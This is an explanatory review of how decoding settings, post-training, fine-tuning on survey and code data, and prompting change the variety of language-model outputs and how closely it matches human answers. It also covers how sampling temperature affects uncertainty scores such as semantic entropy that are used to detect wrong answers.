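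Extra runs also don't make a model more representative. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of Gemma 4 runs from 5 to 50, the model's fit to people's average answers stayed at 0.48 to 0.49. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's own distribution, but that distribution may still differ from people's.

### Can users still change these settings?

For several leading models in late 2026, users have little or no control over temperature, top-k or nucleus (top-p) sampling.

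OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Developers cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither setting is available for those models. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning.

Anthropic has restricted users' choice of sampling settings in stages. In 2025, it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the later Claude Fable 5 model accepts only a temperature of 1, requires any top-p setting to be at least 0.99, and does not support top-k. A top-p of 0.99 removes at most 1% of the probability at each step, so its effect on any one token is very small.

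Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes Fable 5.1's programming interface as the same as Fable 5's, apart from a few listed changes. According to LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to different providers, Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | unavailable | unavailable |
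| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only without reasoning | only without reasoning |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 only | 0.99 or above |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | default only | default only |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no effect | no effect |

The entry for Claude Sonnet 5 comes from the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. For this model, OpenRouter accepts requests that include temperature, top-p or top-k but ignores those settings. A researcher who tried several temperatures through OpenRouter would see no effect on variety, because the model's temperature never changed.

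People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can still choose any decoder. For the restricted models, researchers can measure how much repeated answers vary under the provider's settings, but they cannot repeat Giulianelli and colleagues' comparison of decoders.

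## What changes a model's variability when decoding does not?

Training can change a model's variability far more than the usual decoder settings do. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually makes answers more alike. Fine-tuning on many people's answers to the same questions can bring the spread of the model's answers close to the human level. Some prompts also increase variety, but researchers have rarely checked whether the more varied answers are closer to what people write.

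### What temperature can reach

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(q) = \sum_y q(y)^2$$

If *C* is the probability that two sampled responses match, 1/*C* is an effective number of responses. With four equally likely responses, two samples match a quarter of the time, so the effective number is 4.

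Skobelev and colleagues prove that when temperature is applied to whole texts, the effective number of texts never falls as the temperature rises from zero. It starts at the number of texts tied for most probable, usually one, and approaches the number of texts with nonzero probability. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the upper limit is enormous, and almost any human level of diversity lies between the two limits.

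Reaching that level does not make the responses match, because temperature never changes their ranking. One of the paper's examples has six possible responses, and the target gives high probability to two that the model ranks last. A temperature of about 1.5 produces the right amount of diversity:

| Response | Model | Model at temperature 1.5 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
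| 2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Effective number | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| TVD from target | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0 |

The effective number is now right, but the total variation distance (TVD) has hardly changed. Even an infinite temperature, which makes all six responses equally likely, would leave a TVD of 0.35. Temperature can reproduce a target exactly only if the target is the model's own distribution raised to some power and rescaled.

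The proof does not cover the usual per-token temperature, except for answers of a single token, where the two are the same.

### Matching the entropy of the training data

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared model outputs with the text the models had learned from. They took openings of three to five tokens from the training data and had three base models write the next two to four tokens. A corpus rarely contains many continuations of the same opening, so they estimated entropy from pairs of openings and continuations, subtracting the part due to the openings. The results, from 20,000 samples, are effective numbers of distinguishable continuations:

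| | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Ancestral sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Greedy decoding | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Every decoder produced less varied text than the training data. Between two thirds and four fifths of nucleus sampling's shortfall was also present under ancestral sampling, so most of it came from the model rather than from truncation. The gap remained with continuations of up to 64 tokens and with models of about 7 billion parameters.

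These figures do not measure how much responses to one prompt vary, because the metric treats similar openings as partly the same and so counts differences between their continuations. Greedy decoding scores 219 for OLMo, even though it produces only one continuation for each opening and so has zero entropy for any given opening. The metric also compares the models with a corpus rather than with several people's responses to one prompt.

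Raising OLMo's temperature to about 1.9 brought its entropy up to that of the training data. Wu and Farnia then measured the continuations' precision, which is the share that fall within the estimated range of the training text. They also measured how unlikely the continuations were under an independent language model, where a higher number means less likely.

| OLMo's continuations | Precision | Surprise |
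|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.000 | 4.679 |
| Temperature of about 1.9 | 0.930 | 4.938 |
| Reweighted samples | 0.979 | 3.713 |

At the higher temperature, more continuations fell outside the range of real text, and the average continuation was less likely than real text. So some of the extra entropy came from text unlike the training data.

The last row shows their alternative, which changes neither the model nor the decoder. It generates ten continuations for each opening and assigns them weights that sum to the same total for every opening. An optimisation then searches for weights that raise the entropy while keeping the weighted set close to the original. In a demonstration with 1,000 completions of a sentence about a vibrant North American city, reweighting lowered Toronto's share from 20.6% to 17.7% and raised Miami's from 1.8% to 4.6%. The effective number of different completions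 rose from 13.3 to 17.3.

Reweighting can only redistribute probability among texts the model has already written. In the main test, it raised OLMo's effective number by about 3%, from 366 to 377. Wu and Farnia count the low surprise of the reweighted continuations as an advantage, but these continuations were much more predictable than real text. Sampling at a temperature of 1.9 came closer to the training data's level of surprise. They did not compare the reweighted continuations with people's answers.

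### How post-training narrows outputs

Post-training usually has up to three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, preference training teaches it to favour the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues as early evidence that post-training reduces variety. In that study, reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries more alike, both for the same input and across inputs, but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

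#### Random numbers and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of it. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base model's answers were fairly even, with 7 slightly more common. All the post-trained versions chose 7 much more often, and Meta's own version chose it most of the time. The version with only supervised fine-tuning gave the most even answers of the four.

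They also raised the temperature of the smaller post-trained models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. Their distribution over the valid answers was still less even than the base model's. Much of the added entropy came from tokens that were not valid numbers.

West and Potts measured how close models come to perfect randomness, which is a different standard from human variability. People asked for a random number also favour 7, so a post-trained model could be further from random but closer to people. In West and Potts's poetry test, human judges found the base model's best poem the most original in all four contests and never the most pleasant, but the test included no poems by people for comparison.

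#### Where the narrowing happens

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and averaged the semantic distance between pairs. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

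| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large early drop in Think's diversity to its examples, which came from only two other models. Instruct's examples came from more varied sources, and its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. This second round raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, which is evidence that more varied examples can restore some of the diversity lost in an earlier stage. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because the two versions had different starting points.

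Think's stories used a wider range of word sequences than the base model's (0.80 against 0.23 on a lexical measure), but they differed less from one another in meaning (a semantic distance of 0.20 against 0.54).

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct outputs, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, so most of the lost variety there had come from wrong programs. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity but was much less accurate. It solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93%.

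They also had Think answer without reasoning, and report that this did not restore diversity on any task. Their detailed results contradict this for summaries. On Reddit posts, semantic distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summary quality dropped sharply without reasoning, at least on news articles, so the added variety may not have been useful.

None of these figures compare the models with people. If a base model varies more than people do, as DialoGPT did in the 2023 study, some narrowing would improve the match. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95 throughout, so the figures reflect those decoding settings as well as the models.

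#### Why more preference data may not help

Skobelev and colleagues explain why preference training can narrow outputs however much data it uses. With a common form of the method, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the model before this stage, *r* is the reward and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Suppose the starting model writes two replies equally often, raters' preferences give one a reward 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. The preferred reply becomes *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times as likely, and accounts for 88% of the two. More data would estimate the rewards more accurately, but the formula would still favour the preferred reply, whatever share of people would write it.

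Raters' tastes can add to the effect. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence from *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Supervised fine-tuning has a different target. It trains the model to predict the examples, so if the examples are many people's answers to the same question, a perfect fit would reproduce the human distribution. Skobelev and colleagues tested how quickly a model approaches it, using the collision ratio

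$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

where *q* is the model's distribution and *p* is the human one. A ratio of 1 means the right amount of diversity. Above 1 the model's answers are too alike, and below 1 they are too varied.

#### Why the ratio can err in either direction

If researchers trained the same model many times on different samples of answers, its average ratio for a question would be

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{V + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b}{C(p)}$$

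Here *V* is how much the model's probabilities vary between training runs, summed over the answers, and *b* is the list of its average errors. The first two terms can only raise the ratio. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers people choose most, and can outweigh the other two.

In the earlier question, 60% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, so *C*(*p*) is 0.46. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has a squared error of 0.127 and a last term of −0.253. Its ratio is 0.72, so it is too varied. A model that always answers A has a squared error of 0.26, a last term of 0.28 and a ratio of 2.17.

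The variance term explains why small samples tend to make answers too alike. Six people choosing among three equally popular answers might split four, one and one. A model that copied those frequencies would overuse one answer. On average, copying the frequencies of *n* answers gives a ratio of 1 + (*N* − 1)/*n*, where *N* is the effective number of human answers. In this example, the ratio is 1.33 for six people and 1.02 for a hundred. Language models share what they learn across questions, so this formula does not apply to them directly.

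Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities were known. In one language, the output of models trained from scratch was too varied with the least training data and too uniform with more.

#### A limit on the error

The size of the error has a limit too. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q* is the extra prediction loss the model has compared with a perfect one. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

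$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

with the divergence in natural logarithms. If the loss is within 0.01 of perfect, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The result also holds when graded similarity replaces exact matches, so it covers longer texts. But the divergence adds up over tokens. An excess of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and the bound then allows any difference at all.

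The guarantee applies to the distribution the system samples from. If top-k or nucleus sampling gives zero probability to something people write, the divergence becomes infinite. Truncation can therefore undo the guarantee even for a well-trained model.

#### Results on three surveys

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to the US General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt described a demographic group, such as people of a given age, sex and region, and asked one question. They read the probability of each listed answer directly from the model, without sampling. The table shows the median ratio over thousands of combinations of question and group:

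| Model | GSS, before | WVS, before | ANES, before | After all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

With more than about 3,000 individual answers, every median ratio was within 10% of 1. Fewer answers could make the ratio worse. The smaller Qwen model's ratio on the GSS started at 0.99 and rose to 2.22 early on before coming back down.

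A model can have the right amount of diversity and still give answers distributed differently from people's. The Qwen model's diversity was almost exactly right before fine-tuning, but its median TVD from people's answers, like the other three models', was at least 0.318. After training on all the data, median TVD was between 0.057 and 0.109. Fine-tuning therefore improved both which answers the models gave and how varied they were, which raising the temperature had failed to do in the word-association tests.

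The improvement held for respondents whose answers Skobelev and colleagues had not used in training, with median ratios of 1.03 to 1.08. But those people answered the same questions in the same surveys, so the test does not show that a fine-tuned model would match people on a new question. The full training sets were also very large, with 1.5 to 4.7 million answers each.

#### Results on computer programs

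The same four models were also trained on CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Two complete programs are almost never identical, so Skobelev and colleagues compared their syntax trees. They counted the insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other and converted the count into a similarity score between 0 and 1. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem at a temperature of 1.

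| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Usable programs before | Usable programs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |

Both Qwen models began too varied and both Gemma models too uniform. All four moved closer to 1, although Gemma 2 was already close. The comparison includes only programs that Python could parse, which before training meant about one in seven of the larger Qwen model's programs. It also doesn't check whether the models' programs solved the problem, whereas all the human ones did. Faulty programs may therefore explain part of the Qwen models' initial excess variety. The survey results are stronger evidence, because they compare complete sets of answer probabilities with people's.

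### Asking for a distribution

A user can prompt a model to give a probability for each possible answer, then have a random number generator outside the model pick one according to those probabilities. If the model gives 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, repeated draws will roughly match those percentages, even if decoding is greedy and the model would have answered A every time when asked directly.

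*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Nicole Meister and colleagues, found that models described the distribution of a group's opinions more accurately than they simulated it. Using such descriptions still depends on their being right, and *SimBench* found that instruction tuning made predictions worse on questions that divide people.

Stories and replies have no fixed list of answers for the model to assign percentages to. *Verbalized Sampling* instead prompts the model for several responses at once, with a probability for each. This made outputs more varied in creative writing, but that doesn't show they were as varied as human writing.

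Asking for several answers at once also makes each answer depend on the others. When West and Potts requested ten random numbers in one response, the overall frequencies became more even, but post-trained models most often repeated no number, whereas ten truly random draws from 0 to 10 most often contain three repeats. In Ilia and Aziz's next-word test, ChatGPT matched people less closely when it listed its answers in one response than when it answered separate requests.

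### Changing the language of reasoning

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, varied the language in which a model reasons before it answers. They began the reasoning with a short phrase in the chosen language, then began the answer with a phrase that led the model back to English. For each of 100 open-ended questions they drew 15 answers at a temperature of 0.6, and a separate model grouped the answers that were in effect the same. The score is the number of groups divided by 15:

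| Model | English reasoning | Average of 14 other languages | One answer per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 52.1% |

For Qwen3 8B, mixing reasoning languages raised the number of different answers from about four to between six and seven out of 15. Languages whose internal representations were further from those of English tended to give more variety. Reasoning in one of the other languages lowered quality by only one to two points out of 100, as judged by a language model. Mixing languages at a temperature of 1 gave Qwen3 8B about as much variety as reasoning in English at a temperature of 2.

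Xu and Zhang also used questions from the World Values Survey and scored the entropy of 15 answers from 0 to 100. This table compares mixed languages with simpler methods:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | 40.0 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| Temperature raised to 1 | 39.0 | 32.7 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
| Instruction to give novel answers | 52.7 | 38.0 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
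| Question translated into 15 languages | 52.0 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 67.2 |
| Reasoning in 15 languages | 59.0 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 73.3 |

Mixed reasoning did best on three of the four models. On Qwen3 32B, simply asking for novel answers produced more variety.

The survey has human answers to these questions, but Xu and Zhang did not compare the models' answers with them. Their score is highest when a model picks every option equally often, so a model that scored near the maximum on a question where 90% of people agree would be much too varied.

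## How does decoding affect uncertainty scores meant to catch errors?

Uncertainty scores can help identify answers that are likely to be wrong, so that a person can check them or the system can decline to answer. The effect of decoding depends on how the score is calculated. Some scores use the token probabilities of a single answer, and sampling settings need not change those probabilities. Others measure how much several sampled answers agree, so they depend directly on how the decoder draws the samples.

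A good uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged.

### Scores from token probabilities

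The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, called sequence probability, with a lower probability meaning higher uncertainty. Long answers have low probabilities even when the model gives every token a fairly high probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 40 tokens has 0.015. Some researchers therefore average the log probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them. Mean token entropy is the average entropy of the next-token distributions along the answer, so it also accounts for tokens that the model could have produced but didn't.

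In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested how nine decoders affect these two scores on trivia questions, news summaries, German–English translation and Python programming. All nine decoders are deterministic, meaning they don't sample at random.

Summaries and translations are rarely just right or wrong, so the study used the prediction-rejection ratio instead of AUROC. Suppose a system discards its outputs one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the average quality of the rest. The ratio compares the area under this curve with the area for an ideal ranking, which discards the worst outputs first. Hashimoto and colleagues multiply the result by 100, so an ideal ranking scores 100. A negative score means the ranking tends to discard good outputs before bad ones.

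These are the averages over all tasks for four of the decoders and two of the models:

| Decoder | Zephyr 7B: sequence probability | Zephyr 7B: token entropy | Llama 3 8B: sequence probability | Llama 3 8B: token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 30.5 | 26.8 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| Contrastive search | 31.4 | 28.1 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| Beam search | 26.5 | 22.5 | 14.0 | 4.2 |
| DoLa | 30.8 | 25.4 | 19.7 | 18.0 |

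Contrastive search chooses a probable token whose representation in the model is not too similar to those of earlier tokens. DoLa compares the predictions of the model's final layer with those of an earlier layer to favour factual tokens.

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that contrastive search did best because it avoids repetition. A bad answer that keeps repeating itself can look very certain. But contrastive search beat greedy decoding by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, and some of that lead could come from tuning. The researchers tuned a contrastive search setting separately for each task and quality measure, while greedy decoding has nothing to tune.

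The task mattered far more than the choice of decoder. With greedy decoding and sequence probability, Zephyr scored 82 on one measure of translation quality and −27 on programming, where the more uncertain programs were more often correct. Post-training also mattered, as beam search did better relative to the other decoders on a version of Llama 3 that had only supervised fine-tuning.

Hashimoto and colleagues left temperature and nucleus sampling out of the main comparison but ran a small test of both on Llama 2 7B. With sequence probability as the uncertainty score, the average was 31.2 for greedy decoding, 30.8 for temperature sampling and 31.0 for nucleus sampling at 0.9. They tried temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 but reported only one set of results for all three. They did not test top-k sampling or any score that compares several answers.

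### Semantic entropy

Token-probability scores treat a choice between wordings as uncertainty. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to avoid this. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a separate language model judges.
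3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log_2 p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here *c* is a group of answers with one meaning and *s* is a single answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three answers is 1.36 bits. The first two mean the same thing and form one group, so the semantic entropy is only 0.47 bits.

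Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per trivia question from the 30-billion-parameter model OPT. The answers had an average of 3.9 different meanings on questions the model got wrong and 1.9 on those it got right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. A simpler version, which only counts how many answers share each meaning, worked about as well and does not need the model's probabilities.

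Semantic entropy detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero, so the score misses the error.

### How a low temperature hides disagreement

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Turkey gives Ankara a probability of 0.60, Istanbul 0.30 and Izmir 0.10, and that each name is a single token. The table shows what happens when a researcher samples ten answers at different temperatures:

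| Temperature | Ankara | Istanbul | Izmir | Semantic entropy (bits) | Chance that all ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 54% |

At a temperature of 0.25, all ten samples agree more than half the time, and the model then appears certain. Its own probability for Ankara is still 0.60, so a score based on the unmodified sequence probability would not change. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) also uses the model's unscaled probabilities for its scores, although the temperature affects which tokens the decoder draws. If a program computed token entropy after applying the temperature, the temperature would change the scores directly.

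Lowering the temperature can make semantic entropy worse at catching errors because more questions tie at a score of zero. Lower scores alone would not matter, since AUROC depends only on their order. Suppose a model gives one-token answers to two questions, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 on the easier one and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on the harder one. At a temperature of 1, the chance that all ten samples agree on each question is 0.2%. At 0.25, it is 54%. When this happens, both questions score zero, so the score cannot show which answer is less certain.

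### Which temperature works best for sampled answers?

A high temperature makes the samples less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues found that the best AUROC on trivia questions came at a temperature of 0.5, between the settings that gave the most accurate samples and the most varied ones. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with top-k at 50 and nucleus sampling at 0.9, and report that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details. They separately generated the answer they were judging for accuracy, at a temperature of 0.1. A system can therefore use one set of decoding settings to answer the user and another to estimate uncertainty.

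Later results also show that changing the temperature within a moderate range has little effect on error detection. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), semantic entropy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.816 at a temperature of 0.6, 0.826 at 0.8 and 0.821 at 1. *HACK* (2025) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of wrong answers that looked certain, as the Ankara example would suggest.

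Other researchers consider temperature much more important. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, conclude that it is fundamental to the quality of uncertainty estimates, and that searching for the best value takes a lot of computation. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that at commonly used fixed temperatures, confidence in an answer's meaning was badly calibrated and separated right from wrong answers poorly. Optimising a single temperature improved both. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Changing the temperature can shift all the confidence values, which affects calibration, while leaving most of their order intact.

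The best temperature also depends on the questions. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, trained a classifier to detect errors from a combination of semantic and token-probability measures, then varied the sampling temperature:

| Questions | AUROC at temperature 0.5 | AUROC at temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.700 | 0.461 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.634 | 0.706 |

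On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose samples all had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, which gave the semantic measures more variation in meaning to measure. AmbigQA did not follow this pattern. Each dataset had only about 200 questions, so chance may explain some of these differences.

#### When every sample agrees

Many newer models give such similar answers, even at a temperature of 1, that semantic entropy has trouble catching their errors. Pawar and colleagues found that when models answered wrongly, all the samples had the same meaning in 39% of cases on AmbigQA and 99% on a set of financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven datasets, at best modestly better than guessing. A score computed from the token probabilities of the same samples had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.81.

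Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by comparing their embeddings instead of testing whether each answer implies the other, which may make semantic entropy look worse than it is. Two financial summaries that differ in one figure can have very similar embeddings, so the method may have grouped such summaries together even when one was wrong.

Random sampling may not be the best way to find alternative answers. According to *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, it often produces duplicates when answers are short, and the resulting uncertainty scores vary from run to run. Beam search gave better and more stable scores. The answers it finds help detect errors, but they are not a representative sample of what the model would write.

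### Adjusting the distribution before choosing an answer

Another approach corrects the model's distribution before using it to choose an output. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) draw 20 samples from the model and convert each text into one of a small number of outcomes that matter for the task, such as a score from 0 to 4. They use these samples to estimate the model's distribution over the outcomes and adjust it with a function learned from labelled examples. Minimum Bayes risk decoding then chooses the outcome with the lowest expected loss.

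For example, suppose a model rates the correctness of a text and gives it a 4 in 18 of 20 samples and a 3 in the other two. In labelled examples with this pattern of ratings, the true rating was 4 in 30% of cases, 3 in 45% and 2 in 25%. Answering 4 would give an average error of 0.95 points, while answering 3 would give 0.55, so the system should answer 3. In one of the experiments, the learned adjustment similarly lowered ratings, and effectively stopped the system from ever giving the top one, because nothing in the model's distribution reliably indicated that a text deserved it.

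The adjustment often mattered more than the choice of decoder. With Gemma 3 12B, five decoders without the adjustment got between 79.4% and 80.1% of multiple-choice questions right. Adjusting the distribution first raised this to 89.7%. The average error in rating the similarity of two sentences fell from about 1.0 to 0.65. The adjustment brought little or no gain when the task was to decide whether to answer a trivia question or abstain. The method needs labelled examples, and the task must have a fixed set of outcomes or break down into choices that do.

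Tomov and colleagues stress that calibration improves average decisions but doesn't by itself identify individual errors. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated to correctness, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. A model that is 99% confident in all its right answers and 98% confident in all its wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1 and very poor calibration.

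Task-aware calibration also doesn't ensure that a model's probabilities match people's answers on each question. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on two questions, while everyone answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Across both questions, half of the answers are "yes", as the model predicts, so the adjustment would change nothing.

### Variation that does not indicate an error

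Detecting errors requires a model's answers to vary when the model is likely to be wrong, which is different from matching how people's answers vary. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, a generator that matched people's answers would have a semantic entropy of 1.08 bits, even if the underlying model could have answered correctly every time. The score would then reflect disagreement among people instead of gaps in the model's knowledge.

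Many questions also have more than one right answer. Pawar and colleagues cite an AmbigQA question about the size of a criminal jury, to which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because jurisdictions differ. A model that gave each of these a quarter of the time would have a semantic entropy of 2 bits, more than in the Ankara example, although none of its answers would be wrong. Lowering the temperature would reduce this false alarm, but only by making some of the correct answers appear less often.

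Differences in detail can have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put the two forms in separate groups and so wrongly classified the answer as a confabulation.

Longer texts vary even more, because a writer can choose which facts to include and in what order. Farquhar and colleagues noted that if a sentence in one of GPT-4's biographies were regenerated, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. So they split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy on new answers to those questions. This removes much of the variation in which facts are mentioned, which is part of the variation Giulianelli and colleagues set out to measure.
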